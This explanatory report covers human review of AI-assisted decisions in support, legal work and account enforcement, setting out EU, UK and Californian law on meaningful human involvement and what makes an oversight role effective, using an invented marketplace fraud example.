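# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in customer support, legal work and account enforcement

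## Who reviews what in AI-assisted support, legal and account work

In human review of AI-assisted decisions, a reviewer checks what an AI system has produced about a customer, client or account holder, and may accept, change or reject it. Companies rely on this review in customer support, where AI drafts replies; in legal work, where it prepares documents; and in account enforcement, where it picks out accounts to suspend or restore. How much the reviewer can help depends a great deal on what they are shown and on what has already happened by the time they see it.

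For example, a seller on an online marketplace might buy a new laptop, log in from abroad, change the bank account for her payouts and ask for her whole balance the same evening. If a model flags the account for fraud, an employee has to review the case and either confirm the suspension or clear her.

The employee may be reviewing a score, a recommendation, a draft or an action already carried out, and often several of these at once. In a fraud case, for example, a model may have given a seller a 91% chance of fraud, and software may have turned that score into a recommendation to suspend her. A language model may have drafted the email telling her why, and the payment system may have frozen her payout an hour ago. The employee can rewrite the draft line by line. The score leaves the decision to him in principle, though someone must have decided what counts as high. He can only accept or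 reject the recommendation. He can lift the freeze but cannot undo the delay it has already caused.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, contain nearly the same list: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. In the Commission's example of a recommendation, a system suggests a job candidate, whom people then evaluate. A recommendation that a company applies automatically becomes a decision.

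A recommendation can come close to being a decision in practice. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, warns of workflows that present an output as a recommendation but treat it internally as the default. If an employee must write a paragraph to clear a seller but need only click to suspend her, the recommendation to suspend is close to a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is stricter. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) should treat the system as if it ran on its own. This is practical advice, not the legal test for a solely automated decision.

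The model and its threshold also determine which accounts reach the employee, and he doesn't see the ones they leave out. A fraudster with a score of 60% may never enter his queue.

### When the reviewer looks

To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose a model flags 1,000 accounts a day for fraud. It is right about 900 of them and wrong about the other 100, whose holders have broken no rule. The 1,000 don't include fraud the model misses.

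Prior review means that a person checks the decision before it takes effect. The EDPS considers this the most consequential moment for oversight, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it real-time oversight, in which people halt, modify or override single outputs. A perfect reviewer would clear all 100 wrong flags, and no honest seller would lose a day's trade. But at three minutes a case, the queue takes 50 hours to review every day. Prior review can also come too late to prevent part of the harm, as with the frozen payout. The EDPS gives the more serious example of systems that identify people for arrest, where the police have already detained a suspect by the time the human assessment frees them.

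Real reviewers also make many mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. Review probably helped a good deal, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, and the comparison doesn't show how much real fraud the reviewers let through. Both error rates are far higher than that of the invented model, which gets one flag in ten wrong.

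Appeal review starts when the person affected objects to a decision already in force. The reviewer may know more than anyone did earlier, since the seller can now explain the laptop and send proof of identity. But appeal review covers only the people who object. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. There were roughly 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the unappealed bans were wrong. Many people who didn't appeal presumably knew why they had lost access, and some innocent ones may have given up.

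Even among people who did appeal, the success rate is hard to interpret. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3.3%. The jump in the rate could reflect worse bans, a more generous appeal process or a different mix of people appealing. Anthropic's totals also don't separate appeals decided by people from any decided by software. And appeals can expose only wrongful bans, because a fraudster the company hasn't banned has no reason to appeal.

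A spot check is a review of a sample. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example. If the company draws 100 of the day's 1,000 flags at random, the sample will include about 10 of the 100 wrong flags (between 4 and 16 on most days). The other 90 or so wrongly flagged sellers get no review. Even those in the sample have usually lost their accounts before the review, because spot checks cover decisions that have already taken effect.

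Reviewing a sample gives the company an estimate of how often the model errs, which it can't get from complaints. It can use that estimate to retrain the model or move the threshold, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The estimate is weakest for small groups. Suppose 20 of the day's flags fall on sellers from one small country and half are wrong. A 10% sample would contain two of the 20 on average, too few to reveal a pattern. A sample drawn only from flags will also miss any fraud that the model missed. The EDPS recommends samples with both positive and negative outcomes, which here means including some accounts that the model didn't flag.

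### What an error looks like and who bears it

In customer support, the typical error is a false statement of policy. For example, an agent might send an AI-drafted reply promising a refund within 90 days when the company's rule allows 30. The customer is the first to lose, because she bought something relying on that promise. The company can repair most of the harm by honouring the promise or paying her back, but only if it learns of the error. It may not learn of it when a customer is wrongly told she has no claim, because she may just go away.

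A lawyer who reviews an AI-prepared filing looks for different errors, such as a citation to a judgment that doesn't exist or a deadline that the system has listed as a week later than it is. The client bears the result, and the lawyer, who signed the document, may also have to answer for it. The timing of review matters more here than in support. A lawyer can delete a false citation in a minute before filing, but correcting the record afterwards will probably damage her standing with the court. Missing a limitation date, the last day on which a client can bring a claim, may end the claim permanently. A later appeal to the law firm or a spot check can't revive it, so the client depends almost entirely on review before the deadline.

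In account enforcement, one click restores a wrongly suspended seller's account, but it doesn't recover the orders she lost in the meantime or pay a bill that fell due while her balance was frozen. The review is also harder in one respect, because the employee can't look up whether the seller is honest the way a support agent can compare a draft with the policy or a lawyer can check a citation in a database. He has to infer it from logins, payments and whatever she tells him, and he may never learn whether he was right.

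### Wrongful action and wrongful inaction

Account enforcement can go wrong through wrongful action (a false positive), such as suspending an honest seller, or wrongful inaction (a false negative), such as leaving a fraudster in business to cheat more buyers. Both errors also occur in support and legal work. A support agent can pay a refund that the customer isn't owed or refuse one that she is, and a lawyer can leave in a false citation or strike out a genuine one.

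The two rates are linked. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a classifier for photographs of skin, which will typically label more harmless lesions as cancer if it catches more cancers. Reviewers who clear wrong flags risk clearing correct ones too, because the signs that make them doubt a wrong flag also appear in some correct ones.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the reviewer's task through signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one answer over the other. Write H for the share of wrong flags that a reviewer clears, and F for the share of right flags that the same reviewer clears by mistake. In the standard version of the theory the reviewer's skill is

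d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Now hold the skill fixed, at a d′ of about 2.12, and change only how ready the reviewer is to clear an account. For the invented 1,000 flags this gives:

| Reviewer | Honest holders cleared (of 100) | Fraudsters cleared (of 900) | Honest holders still suspended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
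| Confirms every flag | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow to clear | 50 | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Readier to clear | 80 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Clears at the first doubt | 95 | 285 | 5 | 290 |

Clearing the first 50 honest account holders also clears 15 fraudsters, or 0.3 for each honest holder. Clearing the next 30 honest holders also clears 75 more fraudsters, or 2.5 each, and clearing the last 15 also clears another 195, or 13 each. A reviewer who clears 80 honest holders makes more errors in total than one who confirms every flag without reading it.

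A company might still prefer that reviewer, depending on how much worse a wrongful suspension is than letting a fraudster trade for another day. The company can't determine this from data about the model. The EDPS suggests that training should tell reviewers which error to watch for. It notes that wrongly flagging a legitimate bank transaction annoys and disrupts the customer, while missing a tumour in cancer screening may be fatal. If the company doesn't tell reviewers which error matters more, each will privately choose a threshold, and whether the seller keeps her account will depend partly on who reviews her case.

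A reviewer who can see delivery records or phone the seller is better able to tell honest account holders from fraudsters (a higher d′), and so can clear more honest holders without clearing more fraudsters. Telling reviewers to be more lenient or more severe only moves them to a different row of the table, where they clear more or fewer of both groups.

### Why companies add a reviewer

The obvious reason for human review is accuracy. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, but they warn that the people who intervene can introduce their own errors and biases. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. The EDPS adds that oversight can't replace a sound system, and that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production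 until it is fixed. It doesn't put a number on "frequent", but a company with 100 wrong flags a day has reason to question whether its system should be in production.

Much of the case for human review has little to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons for putting a person into an automated process, including treating the affected person with dignity, giving her reasons she can contest, slowing the process down and protecting jobs. Another is making someone accountable for the outcome. This can be legitimate if the reviewer has the power, information and time to decide. It can also shift blame onto an employee who had none of these, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher M. C. Elish.

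A reviewer needs different powers for each of these purposes. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result. Explaining a decision honestly requires understanding how it was made, but not strictly the power to change it, and a reviewer who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

The aims can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues note that a policymaker may keep a person in the process for the sake of dignity even though the system performs much worse as a result, and they call this tradeoff debatable. In the marketplace case, fairness to the seller is a reason to call her before suspending the account. If she is a fraudster and the payout isn't frozen, the call gives her the evening to withdraw the money. Making the employee answer personally for his decisions can also reduce accuracy. If his manager hears about every fraudster he clears but seldom about the honest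 sellers he suspends, he has a good reason to clear nobody, and all 100 wrong flags would then lead to suspensions.

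## When human involvement in a decision counts as meaningful

If an employee confirms all 1,000 of a day's fraud flags without reading them, the decisions may still count as solely automated under European data protection law. The flagged sellers would then have rights against those decisions that they wouldn't have if a human had made them.

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect, and losing the account through which a seller earns her living is probably a similarly significant one. The Dutch data protection authority took that view of Uber drivers' accounts in August 2026, according to a note by the law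 firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed.

The GDPR permits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the EU reads it as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

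Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it by fabricating human involvement or adding a token gesture, according to joint guidelines on automated decisions and profiling from the EU's national data protection authorities, last revised in February 2018. Otherwise, any company could avoid the rule by having an employee click once. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, companies should also record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

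### When a score is itself the decision

The guidelines deal with an employee who does nothing. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) dealt with a company that said the decision was someone else's.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the case as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients decided whether to lend. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether the score could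 itself be an automated decision.

The Court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision where the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also had a clear effect on the applicant, since the German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

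The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score were treated as preparation for it. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but wouldn't have to explain it to the applicant, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to explain the score but generally wouldn't have the information to do so. The Court interpreted Article 22 to avoid leaving the applicant without an explanation from either company.

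How strongly a business must draw on a score is less clear. The Court set no percentage, and it took the finding about near-automatic refusals from the German court. Suppose the marketplace buys its fraud scores from a vendor and suspends 98 of every 100 sellers who score above 90%. By the same reasoning, the vendor's score could be the decision, even though an employee confirmed each suspension, and the vendor would owe the sellers the safeguards. If the employee cleared 30 of the 100 after reading their files, the argument would be much weaker. A court could rule either way on many cases in between.

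In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what a company must explain to a person once its decision counts as automated. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

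A useful explanation for the suspended seller might be that her score would have been 55% instead of 91% if she hadn't changed her bank account on the day she asked for her balance. She could then explain why she had changed it. But under the Court's ruling, the right to such an explanation depends on the decision being automated under Article 22, so the seller loses that right if an employee's involvement counts as meaningful.

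### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts such decisions where they use sensitive data, Article 22C lists the safeguards, and Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

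The UK also now generally allows a company to automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards, whereas the EU requires one of the three exceptions. Mills & Reeve point out that a company in the UK can rely on its own legitimate interests, which the EU doesn't accept for this purpose.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter on when they apply to automated decision-making (ADM), has five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should

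1. assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,
2. be able to influence the outcome,
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision,
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer can meet either the second or the third criterion without the other, though the two sound alike. If the marketplace authorises its employee to clear sellers but his software has no button for it, he has the authority without the ability. The reverse happens when the software has the button but a manager has told everyone not to use it.

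The ICO's firmest requirement is that a person become involved before the company applies the decision, while it can still change. The people who designed the system don't count, because they finished their work long before any individual case arose. A clerk who only enters data and leaves the decision to the software doesn't count either. The ICO also says that the company should keep a record of how the person was involved in the decision.

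A reviewer should meet the criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Decisions outside the sample have had no human involvement, and sampled decisions qualify only if the reviewer examined them before they took effect.

Companies also have to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, people made that decision. A lettings platform that uses software to assess applicants from their rental history and behaviour is different, because the software evaluates each person. By the same reasoning, a manager's choice of the 90% threshold doesn't alone make the marketplace's suspensions human decisions, since each one still depends on an automated evaluation of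 the seller.

All of this comes from draft guidance, which sets out the regulator's reading of the law. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final guidance that summer. As of early November, it doesn't appear to have come out. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account. Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still called it forthcoming on 9 November.

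### "Assisted" decisions that nobody reviewed

The ICO had already looked at how employers apply the distinction. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it talked to more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Many of these tools score candidates for "fit" based on their written answers and test results. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's resulting report, reports that most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates themselves. The ICO concluded that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

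The ICO's main evidence concerns candidates with low scores. Managers with many applications started with the highest scores, and the ICO frequently saw signs that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates lower down. Managers rubber-stamped some rejections and had no part in others. The same vacancy could therefore involve meaningful human review for the successful candidate, whose answers a manager weighed up, but not for candidates rejected on their scores alone.

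The report doesn't say how many of the employers fell short or how many rejections went unread. The employers took part voluntarily, and those with the most to hide probably stayed away, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

These employers may have been acting in good faith. The ICO acknowledges that companies buy such tools to save labour, and a manager who read every answer from every low-scoring candidate would save very little.

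### California's definition

Under California's regulations on automated decision-making, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. The reviewer must also analyse the output along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using the technology must follow the regulations from January 2027.

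California's standard is close to the European guidelines and the British ICO's draft. It requires a little less technical knowledge than the ICO's draft, since a reviewer could know how to use a score without understanding the system's logic. It is at least as demanding about evidence, because a reviewer who studies only the score has not considered the other relevant information.

The larger difference is in which decisions the regulations cover. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement as defined above. Earlier drafts would also have covered a tool whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but California's privacy agency dropped that wording. The final version has no equivalent of the SCHUFA rule for a score that others draw strongly on. The regulations also apply only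 to decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, so a suspended marketplace seller might struggle to show that they cover her case.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

All three tests concern the reviewer's position and conduct. None requires the decisions to get any better.

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight, which disclaims any legal interpretation, defines oversight as meaningful if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions and isn't just a formality. It defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable. These definitions overlap because both require oversight to improve decisions. It is clearer to call review meaningful when someone able and willing to change the outcome has considered the facts, and effective when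 the outcomes are better as a result.

The invented fraud reviewers from the previous section show why. They were equally skilled, but the one who was slow to clear accounts reduced the total number of errors, while the one who was readier to clear them increased it. If both had read every file before the suspension took effect and had full authority to cancel it, both would meet the legal tests and Article 22 would not apply to their decisions, even though the second reviewer added errors overall.

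A company can also oversee a model effectively without meaningful human involvement in individual decisions. For example, it could use spot checks to find out that its model wrongly flags people who have moved abroad as fraudsters, then retrain it and halve the number of wrong flags. This may help more sellers than any employee reading files, but each decision is still solely automated because nobody reviewed it.

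### Four cases

In an example from the ICO, a recruiting tool marks candidates red, amber or green and shows a manager their answers. Her training tells her to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. She could have read the answers and overruled the tool, but this made no difference to the rejected candidates because she didn't do it. The written instruction to review everyone doesn't change how the rejections are classified either.

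A short review can still be meaningful, though. If the job requires a driving licence and the red mark means only that the candidate has none, the manager can check that in seconds. The employer set the requirement in advance, so she has little left to weigh up. But she can't assess a low score for "adaptability" without reading what the candidate wrote.

The second case is a bank that freezes an account automatically and has an employee review the freeze only if the customer complains. The ICO says that a freeze over suspected fraud can be a significant decision because of its effect on the customer's finances. The freeze is solely automated because no person was involved before it took effect, and a later review doesn't change that, however thorough. The employee's review is human intervention, which a person can demand after an automated decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*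 (2026) distinguishes this from human involvement, which helps determine whether a decision is automated at all.

The bank may have good reason to freeze the account before a person reviews the case, because a thief could empty it in the meantime. UK law allows the freeze if the bank provides the safeguards. In the EU, the bank would also need one of the three exceptions, perhaps a law on fraud prevention. Even with the safeguards, a review can come too late for a customer whose rent is due in a few days. Under the UK rules, a company must act on a challenge without undue delay and within a month, but it can take two more months if the case is complex.

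In the third case, the reviewer agrees with the machine every time because the machine is right. The British and Californian criteria don't require her to disagree. If she reads the files and would have overruled a wrong output, she is meaningfully involved in every decision. But an outside observer couldn't distinguish her from a reviewer who approves every output without reading the files.

A reviewer who always agrees with the model may be checking carefully or barely looking, and the model's error rate helps to distinguish the two. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases, a perfect reviewer will find nothing to change in n independent cases with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The marketplace model gets one flag in ten wrong, so the chance of 50 correct flags in a row is about 0.5%, and an employee who confirms 50 in a row is probably not looking very hard. If the model were wrong only once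 in 1,000 cases, the chance would be 95%, and the company could learn almost nothing from unbroken agreement about how carefully the employee was checking.

The same caution applies to what the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool called HART, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. They may have been deferring to it, but frequent agreement doesn't show that unless one also knows how often the tool was right and what else the officers considered.

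This case is harder under SCHUFA, where the test is how strongly the decision draws on the score. A bank whose careful staff agree with the score in 99% of cases will produce the same statistics as one whose staff simply follow it. The judgment doesn't address whether independent agreement counts as drawing strongly on the score. It would be odd if it did, because a more accurate score would then make careful review look less human. Still, to show that its staff agreed independently, the bank would need records of what they had read and why they agreed.

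The fourth reviewer sees only the machine's summary. She reads it carefully and has full authority to reject the recommendation. The summary lists the suspicious signs from the marketplace example but leaves out a message the seller sent to customer support a week earlier, saying she was moving to Spain. The reviewer confirms the suspension, which is reasonable given what she has seen.

If a reviewer sees only what the software selects, her involvement probably doesn't count as meaningful, because she can correct the software's reasoning but not its omissions. Under the European guidelines, she should consider all the relevant data. California's rules add any other relevant information, and the ICO expects her to take account of the data behind the decision. The ICO is more explicit about review after a complaint, where the company should give the reviewer access to all the relevant data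 and the original facts. She can't realistically read every login record in 1,000 cases, so a summary with links to the original records may be acceptable, provided that she opens them when the decision depends on what they contain.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Under Article 22 and its British successors, a person can demand an explanation, a human review and a chance to contest a decision only if no one was meaningfully involved in making it. That seems to reward a company for adding a nominal reviewer. The ICO tells employers that they may choose between meaningful involvement in every decision and automation with safeguards, so it's natural to ask which is cheaper.

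In the invented marketplace, reading all 1,000 files takes 50 hours a day. If the marketplace instead offers human review on request, and sellers appeal as rarely as Anthropic's banned users did in early 2026, there will be about 35 appeals a day, which take just under 12 hours at 20 minutes each. Clicking "confirm" 1,000 times takes about an hour and a half at five seconds a click. If clicking counted as meaningful involvement, the option that takes the least time would give sellers neither a real review before the suspension nor a right to one afterwards.

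A company whose reviewer only clicks to approve is still making solely automated decisions, and is doing so without the safeguards that might have made them lawful. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* likewise says that nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder for a company to let a vendor make the real decision and keep a person at the end for show. Penalties can be large, and Mills & Reeve put Uber's fine at almost 2% of its worldwide turnover for 2025. But according to the National Law Review, no human assessment took place in that case, so the fine doesn't show how severely a regulator would treat a token review.

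This reply states the law correctly, but it depends on someone finding out how the decisions were made. A rejected applicant who gets an email saying "our team has reviewed your application" can't tell whether anyone read it. The ICO learned what was happening in recruitment because it asked employers to show how they worked, and most of them had sincerely described their tools as decision support. Good records would make evasion easier to detect, although the companies with the weakest review have the least reason to keep them. A log of 1,000 approvals five seconds apart, for example, is hard to explain away.

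The reply also doesn't help a seller whom a careful reviewer suspended by mistake. The reviewer read her file, understood the model and had the authority to clear her, so his involvement was meaningful and Article 22 gives her no right to contest the result. The ICO says that meaningful involvement can work as its own safeguard if it reaches everyone, but it protects better against rubber-stamping than against honest error. A company can close the gap by offering an appeal whether a person or a system made the first decision, and the Digital Services Act already requires a complaint route for many platform users in the EU.

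Lawmakers can also weaken the incentive by making it easier to automate openly. The UK has done this, and the European Commission proposed something similar in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender whose staff could assess loans themselves may struggle to show that automation is necessary.

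The member states have since narrowed the change. Their first compromise text left it out, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* in March 2026. In April the Council presidency brought part of it back. According to an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the prohibition and its three exceptions would stay, and the new reading of "necessary" would appear in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts interpret a law. A Council of the EU draft (2026) from May still contained that reading. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Article 22 remains unchanged until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

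If the May wording survives, a lender could refuse loans automatically, so it would have less reason to employ someone just to make refusals look as if a person had considered them. But applicants would be entitled to a human review only after being refused, and only if they asked for one.

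## How an oversight role is specified

Besides being told to check the model's output, the fraud reviewer in the marketplace example needs to know which accounts he may clear, which records he can open, how long he can spend on a case and what will happen to him if he often disagrees with the model. If the company doesn't decide these things when it designs the job, they will depend on what the software allows and how long the queue is.

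### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, work out what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system, which they take to be the main point of oversight. They name four conditions:

1. Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
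3. Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through with it.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

On their account, oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four.

A "clear" button gives the employee no causal power if it only sends a note that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. A whole committee can also lack causal power. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

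Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge. The employee can do his job without understanding the model's mathematics, as long as he knows roughly when the model goes wrong, what the seller has been doing and what will happen if he clears her.

An overseer's self-control depends on the working conditions an employer sets as well as on character. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect.

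Reviewers' intentions also depend on their employer. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and often sent them debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to validate the notices, and in the EDPS's view they had the power and understanding to override the system. But their performance targets prioritized the number of notices over accuracy, and many processed them without proper review.

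Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, although a reviewer who meets all four conditions may still fail to improve outcomes. The definition partly obscures this because it counts knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the reviewer's objectives. If an employee studies a file carefully and still suspends an honest seller, one can always say that he lacked epistemic access. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why a review failed than for predicting success. They also help a company avoid the wrong remedy, such as training a reviewer whose button has no effect.

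### From conditions to a job

Causal power requires the authority to override a decision, and the reviewer's managers have to respect that authority. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change a job seeker's category. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

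The power to stop the system is separate from the power to clear individual flags. Suppose a courier's tracking service fails and the model flags 40 sellers in an hour because none of their parcels seem to be moving. The employee could clear the flags one at a time while more arrive, but it would be better if he could stop the model from raising that kind of flag.

For epistemic access, the employee needs the case file and some knowledge of how the model uses it. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its outputs. If the employee knows that the model infers a seller's location from her internet connection, he will give less weight to a login from abroad when she may be using a service that disguises her location.

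Training can help with all four conditions. The EDPS says it should cover how the system works, cases in which the system was wrong, the actions the reviewer can take, the tools for taking back control and the purpose of the review. Reviewers also need criteria for a good decision when a task has no clear right answer. Sterz and colleagues add that training can teach people to notice when their attention is slipping.

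Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the system. The EDPS says they can exercise their own judgement only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even having to file a report after each override may lead reviewers to leave an output alone when they doubt they could explain the change. The company still needs a way to deal with a reviewer who clears every fraudulent account. It can check for errors both in clearing accounts and in penalizing them, rather than counting how often the reviewer disagreed with the model.

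Good intentions are harder to specify in a contract. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. If marketplace employees behave the same way, a job description that tells them to treat sellers fairly will have little effect while their managers talk mainly about fraud losses.

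Better jobs for overseers may help somewhat. The EDPS lists stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours among the conditions for real oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies research on work design to these jobs, suggests that people are more likely to have appropriate intentions when their work is satisfying, though it accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone who acts in bad faith. Badly designed work can also cause the opposite error to rubber-stamping. Sterz and colleagues mention people who deliberately override outputs just to feel needed.

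The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 to help organisations design this kind of review. It offers examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice. A company that has only trained its reviewers has addressed the first of these areas and perhaps little else. In the Polish case, much of the trouble was with process and governance, because advisers had too many cases and their managers didn't want them to intervene.

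### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing systems it classes as high-risk between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The system must enable the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to

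- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all, and
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

Sterz and colleagues, who studied a nearly final version of the Act, find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements on understanding correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates what people do. They also criticise the list for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits, and for leaving out the system's inputs.

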